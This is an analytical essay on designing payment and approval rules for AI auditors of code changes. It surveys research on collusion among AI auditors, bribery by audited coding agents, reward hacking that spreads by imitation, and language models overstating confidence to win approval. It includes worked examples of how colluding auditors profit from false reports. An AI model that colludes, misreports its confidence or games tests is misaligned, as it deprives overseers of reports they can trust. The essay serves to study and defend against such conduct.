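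Colluders can still raise their *expected* pay. Suppose both believe the probability of a fault is 0.3 and know that the third auditor will report 0.5. Their expected total rises by 0.4 for every unit they add to r₁ + r₂, so they do best by both reporting 1, which gains them 0.56 over reporting honestly. Under the plain Brier score, auditors with the same belief have nothing to gain from colluding. The new rule could therefore be worse than the Brier score when the auditors are copies of one model, since copies often have the same beliefs. Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether a strictly proper rule can prevent expected gains as well.

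Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes dividing the auditors into random pairs and paying each the difference between its score and its partner's. He concludes that this removes expected gains, but his proof for the paired scheme covers only deals between partners. If two of four auditors collude, they are paired with each other a third of the time and gain nothing. Otherwise they keep the full 0.08, so they gain about 0.053 on average and never lose. The question therefore remains open.

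Without an ideal rule, a firm can pay the plain Brier score, keep each auditor's pay separate and collect all reports before the auditors can compare them. At a payment scale of 24c, where c is the cost of one inspection, the pair's sure gain in the example is a moderate 1.9c, about what they spend inspecting the change.

### Bribes from the audited agent

Suppose the coding agent would pay up to V to have a faulty change accepted, after allowing for any penalty it expects if the fault comes to light later. An auditor with belief q that reports r loses A(q − r)² in expected pay, where A is the payment scale. No bribe can satisfy both sides if

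A(q − r)² > V.

Spot checks don't alter this condition for a risk-neutral auditor, provided the firm divides each tested score by the check probability.

The quadratic loss is a weakness here because slightly understating the fault probability may be enough to get a change accepted. Suppose the firm accepts every change with a reported fault probability below 0.10. The table shows what an auditor loses by reporting just under that threshold, at the scales that make an imperfect inspection worthwhile when the fault rate is 10%.

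| Auditor's belief | Loss under the Brier score (scale 24c) | Loss under the kinked score (scale 13c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.06c | 0.7c |
| 0.30 | 1.0c | 2.9c |
| 0.64 | 7.0c | 7.8c |

Under the Brier score, the coding agent can bribe the auditor to approve a mildly suspicious change for almost nothing, because the auditor's loss grows with the square of the distance between its belief and the acceptance threshold. A score with a kink at the threshold makes the loss proportional to that distance, so the bribe must be larger. Neither score protects the firm if approval of a clearly suspicious change is worth more than about 8c to the coding agent.

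Gary Becker and George Stigler studied bribery of police and inspectors in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). Their remedy is to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismiss any who take bribes. If p is the chance of detection and B the bribe, an enforcer near retirement stays honest when the extra pay is at least

((1 − p)/p) × B.

If a bribe has a 10% chance of being detected, an enforcer at the end of a career must earn a premium of nine times the bribe to stay honest. Earlier in a career, the enforcer also stands to lose future premiums, so a premium equal to the interest on that sum is enough. To avoid overpaying, the employer can charge an entry fee equal to the full sum and return it as a pension after honest service. Becker and Stigler also suggest letting private enforcers keep the fines they collect, so that an offender can't bribe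 them with less than the fine. The premium works only on an auditor that values its future position. With an AI auditor, the vendor is usually the party that can post a deposit and fear losing a contract.

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses a chain of principal, supervisor and agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions under which the agent works, and can hide it but can't forge it. If the proof would lower the agent's pay, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it. Tirole assumes that the two can enforce such a side deal, and shows that at least one of the principal's best contracts leaves them no profitable deal to make. This contract must pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting damaging evidence as the agent would pay to suppress it.

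In the running example, the evidence could be a test that the change fails. If the coding agent earns a bonus V for each accepted change, the firm must pay the auditor at least V for each such test to deter collusion. If the auditor catches 80 of 100 faults a month, this costs the firm at least 80V a month, even when no bribe occurs. The firm can reduce the cost by lowering the bonus, but that also weakens the coding agent's incentives. The firm also has to run each submitted test itself and confirm that the test is fair, or the auditor could collect V for inventing faults.

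### Random assignment and rotation

If the firm draws auditors at random, the coding agent can't win over a particular auditor in advance, as factories in Gujarat could before the experiment there. The agent could still approach whichever auditor the firm draws, so the firm should also hide the auditor's identity until the auditor submits its report.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) calculates how well random assignment limits rings of scientific reviewers who give one another's papers top scores. If a paper's R reviewers are drawn at random from a pool of A that includes m of the author's allies, the chance of drawing at least one ally is at most Rm/A. In a simulated pool of 10,000 with four reviewers per paper, a ring of 20 won only 0.243% of its papers through collusion. When reviewers could request papers and the organisers granted 30% of allies' requests, the figure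 rose to 71.0%, and a larger pool would not have reduced it. Auditors therefore shouldn't choose what they audit.

Small pools of auditors give much less protection. If a coding agent colludes with two of a firm's ten auditors, random assignment will send about a fifth of the agent's changes to one of those two. Shelby's small committees have a similar weakness. Adding more copies of the same model to a pool also gives little protection, because all of them would probably accept the same deal.

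A firm may also fail to notice a deal in its overall figures. In the conference simulations of *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a deal between two reviewers raised a participant's chance of having a paper accepted from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded, the average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002, because the promoted papers were about as good as the ones they displaced.

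In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested rotation on pairs of language-model agents that check each other's work. A rule told each agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, but the logs never fit in the messages. Agents were rewarded for verdicts that matched the true quality of the work, so accepting usually earned the reward. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work without the logs, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued from it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

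| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are blank | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy and stopped the reward, the fresh copy never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, mutual acceptance often returned. With Gemini, it appeared within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were fresh. With GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15, and with DeepSeek, it appeared in every run in both conditions. Mutual acceptance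 also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different model family.

A firm that rotates auditors should therefore also clear the memories of those that remain and remove whatever made the deal attractive. But the experiment provides little evidence about bribery, because the agents seem to have been working around an impossible rule rather than protecting each other's mistakes. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faults in one agent's work, partners with a history of mutual acceptance accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

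### Rewards for exposing a deal

Competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a price cartel. They propose similar immunity or bounties for AI agents.

The bounty for exposing a deal has to be larger than the auditor's share of the profit, which the auditor would lose, but smaller than the fine on the other party. If it is larger than the fine, the two can stage a deal, expose it and split the difference. Setting such a bounty may be impossible with AI agents, because a fine has little effect on a model that its owner can slightly modify and relaunch under a new name. Idowu and colleagues consider this problem of identity unsolved. They also warn that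 agents may file false reports about competitors, and that an agent can't confess to collusion if it learned the behavior without representing it as collusion.

Their main example of a leniency scheme is a theoretical proposal for pricing algorithms, so how language-model auditors would respond is untested. Results for one kind of agent may not carry over to another. In a pricing simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, a large enough penalty brought collusion between learning algorithms close to zero. The penalty in Cahyono's experiment had much less effect, perhaps because the language models only read about it, whereas the pricing algorithms were trained on it.

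### Agreement, imitation and shared error

Suppose two auditors each catch 80 of a month's 100 faults, and 15 of the faults they miss are the same. If their mistakes were independent, they would share only about 4 misses. They may have agreed to let those faults through, one may have copied the other, or both may have the same blind spot. Idowu and colleagues call distinguishing coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge of monitoring AI agents. The firm can learn more about the cause by running fresh copies of the auditors under different conditions.

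| What the firm changes | If they had a deal | If one copied the other | If they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's messages or reports | Fewer shared misses | Fewer shared misses | No change |
| One sees the other's reports but can't reply or share pay | Fewer shared misses | No change | No change |

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave two agents in a team a private channel through which they could make deals. Each team of language-model agents divided up work, such as software tasks or hospital transfers, to maximise a joint reward. The researchers measured how much closer the pair came to its best possible rewards than the rest of the team did. With no instruction to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. When the researchers instructed the pair to maximise its own combined reward, it rose in 15.

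These counts include any increase, however small. If the channel had no effect and increases and decreases were equally likely, 11 or more of the 19 models would show an increase about a third of the time, and 15 or more would about 1% of the time. The count for unprompted agents is therefore weak evidence of collusion, while the count for prompted agents is fairly strong evidence. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that the channel gave the pair more room to communicate, which could help the pair without any collusion.

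The results differed when a judge model read the messages and scored them for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The score rose by at least one point in 2 of the 19 models without the instruction and in 15 with it. Across models, larger increases in this score were not associated with larger increases in the pair's advantage. Some agents planned to collude but didn't act on the plan, so a firm needs to examine what agents do as well as what they write.

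Belonging to a group can also change behaviour beyond what the group's rewards explain, so an analysis of payoffs alone would miss this effect. In the language-model part of *When Reviews Gate Access*, reviewers could mark down rivals' papers. DeepSeek agents in a ring did so 75% of the time when they had the chance, compared with 12% for agents outside it. When the prompt told ring members to count only their own papers, the rate fell to 39%, still about three times the outsiders' rate.

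Cheating can spread among agents by imitation, without any agreement to collude. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Copying didn't increase when the cheater also posted a message endorsing the cheat, so persuasion seems to have had little effect.

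The experiments also show how agents can behave alike without any contact. In the first round, before the record held any submissions, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases without it. An observer who saw only the first-round submissions might have suspected an agreement among the agents.

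Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%. In a separate comparison, 82% of warned agents still cheated when the record marked a cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

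Most of these results come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The agents were writing code rather than auditing it, but the results still matter for auditors because a false "pass" visible to other coding agents can do more harm than letting one fault through. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

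Outside experiments, imitation is harder to establish. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case where undesired behaviour seemed to spread through a large group of agents sharing a message board. The agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may only have encouraged them. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the behaviour.

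## When the report also decides who is approved or selected

A bribe gives an auditor a stake in the decision its report triggers. The firm can unintentionally create the same kind of stake if an agent gets permission, attention or further work by giving high reports. Suppose an auditor judges a code change and states the probability r that its verdict is correct. If r is at least 0.7, the firm acts on the verdict without asking a human reviewer. Hidden tests later show whether the verdict was right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0), whatever the firm did with it. If the auditor's training also rewarded it for having its verdicts accepted, its report can earn it both a score and acceptance without review. The auditor is then tempted to overstate r, because r here is the probability of success rather than of a fault.

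### Crossing a cutoff

Suppose permission is worth b to the auditor, in the same units as the score, and the firm pays η times the Brier score. An auditor whose belief lies a distance d below the cutoff can report the cutoff instead. It gains b and loses ηd² in expected score, so the misreport pays whenever

b > ηd².

With η = 1 and d = 0.1, the loss is 0.01. An auditor with q = 0.6 will therefore report 0.7 if permission is worth more than a hundredth of a perfect score.

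Giving the score more weight narrows the range of beliefs affected but doesn't eliminate it. If b = 0.04 and η = 1, every auditor with a belief between 0.5 and 0.7 overstates. Multiplying η by 4 halves the width to 0.1, and multiplying it by 100 shrinks it to 0.02. Zhou and colleagues call this problem *threshold manipulation*. They prove that for any finite η and any positive benefit, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by misreporting. A small lie that crosses the cutoff earns the full benefit, but its penalty is proportional to the square of its size.

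Making the decision gradual removes the jump, but the agent still has a reason to overstate. Suppose the firm accepts a verdict with probability a(r), which rises smoothly with the report r. A tiny overstatement then barely lowers the agent's expected score, but it raises the chance of acceptance in proportion to its size. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* proves that under a smooth strictly proper score, honesty is best at every belief only if a(r) is the same for all reports. A firm with such a rule does not use the reports to decide which verdicts to accept.

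### Subtracting the benefit from the pay

One remedy is to reduce the agent's pay by whatever it gains from the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. She will hold a ceremony in the town park if the chance is low and rent a private banquet hall if it is high. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if she rents it, so under an ordinary score he has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. Under a *compensation rule*, the mayor pays him a proper score minus whatever he gains from her decision. The gain and the deduction cancel, so his total reward is the score alone.

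In the auditing example, the firm deducts b whenever it accepts a verdict without review. An auditor with q = 0.6 then expects 0.76 from an honest report and 0.75 from a report of 0.7, however much it values permission. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus the benefit of the decision taken, so the principal can use any proper score but must make the deduction.

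The deduction can leave the expert owing money. If permission is worth 2 and the score is at most 1, an auditor pays the firm at least 1 for each verdict it accepts. An expert that is free to refuse might then say nothing and hope that the principal still makes the decision the expert prefers. To prevent this for every expert, the principal may have to offer as much as the largest difference in value to the expert between any two decisions. Compensation is therefore cheapest for experts with small stakes or with interests close to the principal's. This problem matters less for a model in training, because it can't refuse and its reward can be negative.

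The mayor doesn't have to reveal in advance how she will decide. She can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever benefit the forecaster gets from her decision, as long as he can check that decision afterwards. But she has to know what each decision is worth to him. If she knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ, he can gain up to 2δ by lying, or up to δ if she always deducts the same point in the range, such as the midpoint.

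Small errors in the deduction can cause large misreports. Under the Brier score with η = 1, a possible gain of δ makes misreports of up to √δ worthwhile, so a possible gain of 0.01 can shift a report by 0.1. The damage to decisions is smaller, because a misreport changes a decision only if it crosses a threshold, and near the threshold the principal is almost indifferent between the two decisions. Boutilier recommends making the score's curve bend most sharply near the thresholds where a wrong decision does the most harm.

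A principal that can't estimate the benefit might keep its policy secret, which weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Boutilier also suggests that randomising the decision could restore honesty if the score is curved sharply enough. The proof in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* rules this out for smooth scores, because some benefit would still vary with the report.

### Raising the bar

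Sometimes the principal can't deduct anything. Another team may control the training process that produces the score, and an AI agent has no money to hand over. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* analyzes what a principal can achieve by controlling only the approval rule a(r).

In this model, the agent earns β times the score and values approval at γ. Under the Brier score, it chooses r to maximise

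γ × a(r) − β(r − q)²,

so only the ratio γ/β matters. Suppose the firm gains 3 by accepting a correct verdict and loses 7 by accepting a wrong one, compared with sending it to a human. It then breaks even at a belief of q_min = 7/10 = 0.7, and would like to accept every verdict above that point and none below.

If γ/β = 0.04, approval is worth an overstatement of up to √0.04 = 0.2. A bar at 0.7 would therefore let in auditors with beliefs as low as 0.5. The firm can correct for this by raising the bar by the same amount:

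bar = q_min + √(γ/β) = 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9.

An auditor whose belief is exactly 0.7 is then indifferent between reporting it honestly and reporting 0.9. The table shows what auditors with other beliefs do, and gives the cost of overstating in units of β. Approval is worth 0.04β.

| Belief | Cost of reporting 0.9 | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0900 | 0.60 | no |
| 0.69 | 0.0441 | 0.69 | no |
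| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.90 | yes |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | yes |
| 0.95 | none needed | 0.95 | yes |

Only auditors with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.9 overstate, and they all report exactly 0.9. Overstating is too expensive for auditors below 0.7, and those above 0.9 are approved without it. The firm wants to approve the auditors who overstate, so it makes the same decisions as it would if it could see every belief.

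The square-root formula applies only to the Brier score. For any strictly proper score, the right bar is the report at which an auditor with belief q_min would lose exactly as much score by making it as approval is worth. Under the log score with the same ratio, the bar is about 0.82. The bar doesn't depend on how common good verdicts are, whereas a seller's best reserve price in an auction depends on how buyers' valuations are distributed.

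### Why the best rule distorts reports

An *affine* rule makes the chance of approval follow a straight line over the whole range of reports, as in a(r) = r. Under the Brier score, such a rule does little harm to the reports. With γ/β = 0.04, auditors overstate by 0.02 unless their belief is close to 1, and the firm can correct for this by subtracting 0.02. But an auditor with a belief of 0.6 then gets approval 62% of the time and one with a belief of 0.8 gets it 82% of the time, when the firm wanted 0% and 100% respectively.

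*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* proves that if some rule sorts agents perfectly, the principal's best rule is not affine. Perfect sorting requires the chance of approval to rise from 0 to 1 over a limited range of reports, and every rule that does this gives some agents a reason to overstate. The principal's best rule therefore makes the reports inaccurate.

This doesn't hurt the firm if it uses the report only to decide on approval. It matters when someone else reads the number, as in the paper's example of a clinician who acts on a triage score. A report of 0.9 could now come from any belief between 0.7 and 0.9, and no later correction can recover which one. Averaging many reports doesn't help, because they all err in the same direction, so an insurer that used them to set premiums would charge the wrong amounts.

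If other people need the numbers, the principal has to charge for approval. The paper shows that any mechanism that makes honesty optimal here pays a proper score, minus exactly γ when it approves, the same deduction Boutilier derived. The charge makes reports honest, but it doesn't improve approval decisions if a suitable bar exists. A firm that controls the auditor's training can instead give accuracy four times as much weight, which reduces γ/β to 0.01, lowers the bar from 0.9 to 0.8, and halves the width of the range of beliefs that share one report.

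### When approval is worth too much

Reports can't exceed 1, so a suitable bar exists under the Brier score only if

γ/β ≤ (1 − q_min)².

With q_min = 0.7, the limit on γ/β is 0.09. If γ/β were 0.16, auditors with beliefs as low as 0.6 would report 1 to win approval, and no bar could exclude them. The log score has no such limit, because reporting certainty without being certain carries an infinite expected penalty.

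Above the limit, the firm can make approval less attractive by granting it only some of the time. It approves only reports of 1, with probability 0.09/0.16, or about 56%. An auditor with a belief of 0.7 is again indifferent, auditors above 0.7 report 1, and those below report honestly. The firm sorts the verdicts correctly but sends 44% of the good ones to human reviewers. No rule that denies approval to nearly every auditor below 0.7 does better. Whether the firm would gain by approving a few of them is still an open question.

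### How steep the rule has to be

A firm that doesn't want to refuse a report of 0.899 and accept one of 0.900 can instead raise the chance of approval gradually, provided that the chance reaches 1 at the bar of 0.9 and stays low enough below it. For a report r between 0.7 and 0.9, the highest safe chance is (r − 0.7)²/0.04. Any higher chance would attract auditors with beliefs just below 0.7.

The chance of approval has to rise steeply near the top. An auditor with a belief just above 0.7 that has already raised its report almost to 0.9 loses about 0.4β in score per unit of further increase. The chance of approval must therefore rise with a slope of at least 0.4/0.04 = 10, or the auditor will stop short of 0.9. In general, the minimum slope under the Brier score is 2/√(γ/β). A straight line from 0 at a report of 0.8 to 1 at a report of 0.9 just meets this minimum, and approves the same auditors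 as the sudden bar.

If the slope is too gentle, auditors whose beliefs are slightly above 0.7 choose reports that don't guarantee approval, so the firm sends some of their verdicts to human review unnecessarily. The loss is small because the firm gains little from approving these verdicts. For slopes just below the minimum, the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall. If beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the firm would lose at most 0.03% of the value of perfect sorting by using the best rule with a slope of 9 instead of 10.

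A smooth rule (one with no corner) can't sort perfectly if the bar is below 1. It has to level off as it approaches 1, which makes the last part of the rise not worth its cost to the auditor. But it can come as close to perfect sorting as the firm likes, so steepness is the constraint that matters in practice.

### Competing for a few places

Raising the cutoff for approval works when the firm sets the cutoff, but when agents compete for a limited number of places, their rivals' reports determine it. Suppose three auditors each report a possible fault and the probability that it is real, and the firm has time to investigate only one. Each auditor places a value of 1 on having its own finding investigated.

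Zhou and colleagues designed *Audited Pivot Scoring* for this situation. Each agent's payment has four parts:

- The firm deducts the benefit of selection from any agent it selects.
- It charges each selected agent for the value that the others lose by its presence. To calculate this *pivot charge*, the firm removes the agent, selects again from the remaining reports, and measures how much more the others would have been worth.
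- It pays a selected agent the value of its place if a check confirms the finding.
- It pays every agent η times the Brier score of its report if it checks the finding.

The last two parts of the payment depend on outcomes, so the firm pays them only for the findings it checks. It divides both parts by the probability of a check, as with any random sample of reports.

In the example, let the place be worth 1 and η = 1. One auditor believes that its finding is real with probability 0.5, and the others report 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows the auditor's expected payoff from honestly reporting 0.5 and from reporting 0.61 to win the place.

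| | Honest report of 0.50 | Report of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 1 |
| Deduction for that benefit | 0 | −1 |
| Pivot charge | 0 | −0.60 |
| Expected credit for a real fault | 0 | 0.50 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.7500 | 0.7379 |
| Total | 0.7500 | 0.6379 |

Without the deduction and the charge, the auditor would have gained 1 from selection by lying and lost 0.0121 in score. Under the full rule, it loses 0.1121 by lying. An auditor with a belief of 0.7 would be selected with an honest report, pay the same charge of 0.60 and expect a credit of 0.70, so it would want to be selected.

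If there are several places, each agent's charge reflects how far its rivals would move up without it. In the experiments, first place was worth 1 and second place 0.63. With reports of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the agent in first place pays 0.37 × 0.6 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.54, and the agent in second pays 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.32.

### What the theorem guarantees

Apart from an amount the agent can't influence, its expected pay has three parts: the value of its own place, judged by its true belief; the value of the others' places, judged by their reports; and the weighted Brier score. The firm selects agents to maximise the total reported value, so if the agent reports its belief, the firm maximises the sum of the first two parts, and no lie can lead to a better selection for the agent. This construction goes back to Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves in the early 1970s. On its own, it leaves the agent indifferent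 between reports that lead to the same selection, but the Brier score removes that indifference.

Zhou and colleagues prove that r = q is the only best report whatever the other agents report, and that a misreport of size d costs at least ηd². It follows that an agent whose choice falls short of the best expected pay by at most s can't be further from its belief than

√(s/η).

With η = 1, an agent that comes within 0.01 of the best pay can therefore still misreport by as much as 0.1.

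Deducting the benefit and paying the Brier score is enough to make the honest report better than any other. Zhou and colleagues call this simpler rule *Compensated Proper Scoring*, credit it to Boutilier, and show that it satisfies the same bound on misreports. The full rule's pivot charge and credit for real faults add a penalty for lies that change the selection. In the example, the compensated score alone would cost the lying auditor only 0.0121, about a ninth of what the full rule would.

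### Experiments with competing language models

Zhou and colleagues tested the problem on 200 web-search queries. For each query, six agents built on two small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro competed for two places. The researchers recorded what each agent had found and how likely the agent estimated it was to be relevant. They then held these fixed and varied only the payoffs. Selection was worth 1, and the Brier score had a weight of 1.

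The agents' reports were noisy even without an incentive. When the researchers asked for the confidence again, the answers differed from the recorded ones by 0.185 on average. Compared with this neutral repeat, the promise of selection raised stated confidence by 0.218 and led 95.8% of the agents that had been below the cutoff to cross it. Adding the Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of these agents still crossed the cutoff.

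Crossing the cutoff would have raised the payoff for the rest as well. With both weights equal to 1, the benefit of selection exceeds the Brier penalty at any distance from the cutoff, so an agent that knew the cutoff and maximised its stated payoff would always have crossed it. The models crossed less often than their payoffs gave them reason to, but a model trained on those payoffs might cross more often.

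In another test, a tool showed each model the expected payoff of every report it could make, without marking the best one. The model then chose a report.

| | Brier score alone | Compensated score | Audited Pivot Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from recorded belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Same selection as under honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
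| Chose a report with the highest payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Average Brier loss | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

Under the Brier score alone, crossings were more common with the tool than without it, which is consistent with agents without the tool having partly failed to work out what paid best. Deducting the benefit removed most of the distortion. The simpler compensated score led to the honest selection 7 percentage points more often than Audited Pivot Scoring did (95% interval 1.5 to 12.5). Audited Pivot Scoring had slightly fewer crossings, by 1.3 percentage points, and a slightly lower Brier loss.

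That lower loss isn't evidence of greater honesty, because the recorded beliefs had an average Brier loss of 0.414. Reports that scored better must have differed from those beliefs in ways that happened to help. On average, the beliefs were also less accurate than always answering 0.5, which would give a loss of 0.25. DeepSeek's beliefs had a loss of 0.138, compared with 0.575 and 0.528 for the two Qwen models. Even a payment rule that elicits beliefs perfectly will pass such errors on to the firm.

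Better individual probabilities don't guarantee a better selection either. When the agents first revised their beliefs together, their probabilities moved closer to the outcomes on average (the loss fell from 0.414 to 0.198), but the quality of the documents selected from honest reports fell from 0.453 to 0.364 on a standard ranking measure.

### What the pivot charge adds

Zhou and colleagues replaced the models' choices with a program that picked the best-paying report, so that they could test the mechanisms without the models' mistakes. When the program made no errors, the compensated score and Audited Pivot Scoring both produced completely honest reports. In a second task, in which specialist agents diagnosed database failures, switching from the Brier score alone to Audited Pivot Scoring raised the success rate of the top two choices from 62.7% to 90.7%. These runs confirm that the payments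 work as the theory predicts for agents that maximise them, but they don't show how language models behave.

The pivot charge made a difference when the researchers added random errors to the program's payoff estimates. With errors of typical size 0.05, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases under the compensated score and 11.2% under Audited Pivot Scoring. The smallest loss an agent would take from a lie that changed the selection averaged 0.646 under Audited Pivot Scoring, 1.93 times as much as under the compensated score. Raising the compensated score's weight to about 8 gave similar results, but also multiplied the score's contribution to payment variance by 64.

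This advantage didn't fully carry over to the models that used the tool. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, they chose a best-paying report less often and reproduced the honest selection less often. Random errors apparently don't closely resemble the mistakes language models make when reading a more complicated payoff table. A firm whose agents can calculate their payoffs reliably may do as well with the simpler rule.

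### Benefits the principal can't see

All these remedies require the principal to know how much the agent values approval or selection. When the deducted benefit was exact, Zhou and colleagues found that both Audited Pivot Scoring and the compensated score led to exactly the honest selection in 100% of cases. With a 5% error in the deduction, the rate fell to 46.5% for Audited Pivot Scoring and about 15% for the compensated score.

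The example with one place shows why the pivot charge helps. Suppose the firm deducts 0.95 from a benefit of 1, leaving 0.05. Under the compensated score, an auditor at a distance g below the cutoff crosses it if g² is less than 0.05, which includes every auditor within 0.22. Under Audited Pivot Scoring, the auditor crosses only if g + g² is less than 0.05, so it must be within about 0.05 of the cutoff. The pivot charge narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it. Zhou and colleagues prove that any leftover benefit, however small, makes lying profitable for some agents close enough to a sharp cutoff.

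The firm needs the same knowledge to raise the bar correctly. Suppose it sets the bar at 0.9 because it believes that γ/β is 0.04. If the true figure is 0.09, the firm will approve auditors with beliefs as low as 0.6. If it is 0.01, auditors with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.8 don't value approval enough to lie for it, and the firm wrongly refuses them. For an AI agent, both weights result from training, and nobody can observe them directly. A bribe from the coding agent for an accepted verdict would also raise γ without the firm's knowledge.

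### Collusion and other gaps

The model behind the raised bar has only one agent, and the theorem for Audited Pivot Scoring assumes that each agent acts alone. Agents can gain by colluding under the pivot charge, because each agent's charge depends on its rivals' reports. Suppose three auditors with beliefs of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 compete for one place. If all are honest, the first wins and pays 0.60. If the second agrees to report 0.3, the first still wins but pays only 0.30. The second loses 0.09 in expected score, so the two have a net gain of 0.21 to share. The firm investigates the same finding, but it receives a false report and collects less.

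The compensated score rules out this deal because no agent's pay depends on another's report. That is a reason to prefer it when the competing auditors share an owner or can pay each other. Hidden side payments for selection would still defeat the score, since the firm can't deduct a benefit it doesn't know about.

Zhou and colleagues also treat each agent's submissions as fixed and study only the confidence it attaches to them. An auditor that can choose its submissions might submit trivial faults it is sure about instead of serious ones it is less sure about. The pivot charge wouldn't discourage this unless the firm valued each place by how serious the submitted fault was.

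The guarantees also cover only a single round. An agent that expects its record to bring future work has a further benefit to protect, which the firm would have to estimate and deduct. But *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* suggests that a credible threat to withdraw an agent's autonomy if it overstates could make approval less tempting. The firm would need time to act on such a threat, because the number of outcomes needed to detect an overstatement grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the overstatement quadruples the wait.

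Finally, the firm must be able to score a report whatever it decides. Zhou and colleagues can check even the candidates that weren't selected, since the documents still exist. A software firm may be unable to check a change it rejected if the only real test was to deploy it.

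## When acting on the report changes what can be measured

Suppose the auditor reports a 0.9 probability that a code change has a fault, and the firm withdraws the change. If deployment was the only real test, nobody learns whether the warning was correct. Repairing the change causes the same problem, because later tests measure the repaired version. Even an auditor with no private interest in approval can then have a stake in the decision, because it affects the auditor's score.

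A similar gap exists in neurological prognosis, where the judgment that a forecasting model is meant to support can affect whether doctors ever observe a patient's recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary measures to evaluate models on patients whose outcomes are certain. For the other patients, it relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened.

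### Scoring an outcome nobody observed

Suppose the firm gains 1 from releasing a sound change and loses 4 from releasing a faulty one. It breaks even when the probability of a fault is 0.20, so it withdraws every change whose reported probability is 0.20 or more.

If the firm records withdrawn changes as "no fault", the auditor that reported 0.9 gets a Brier score of only 0.19. A report of 0.20 would also have led to withdrawal and would have scored 0.96, so the auditor does best to report every warning as 0.20. It also gains by reporting 0.20 for ordinary changes, because an honest report of 0.10 scores only 0.91 on average. An auditor that reports 0.20 every time without reading the changes therefore scores 0.96, compared with the careful auditor's average of 0.949, and the firm withdraws every change.

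The firm could instead score only the changes it releases and pay nothing for the rest. An auditor with q = 0.9 then earns 0 from an honest report and expects 0.41 from a report of 0.19, which is low enough for the firm to release the change to customers. If the firm pays a fixed fee and subtracts penalties, auditors gain by reporting too high instead of too low. An auditor with q = 0.10 expects a penalty of 0.09 if it reports honestly and none if it flags the change, so it can avoid all penalties by flagging every change.

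Released changes are also a misleading sample for retraining the auditor. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which every accepted case has the same outcome, so the data contain no information about rejected cases.

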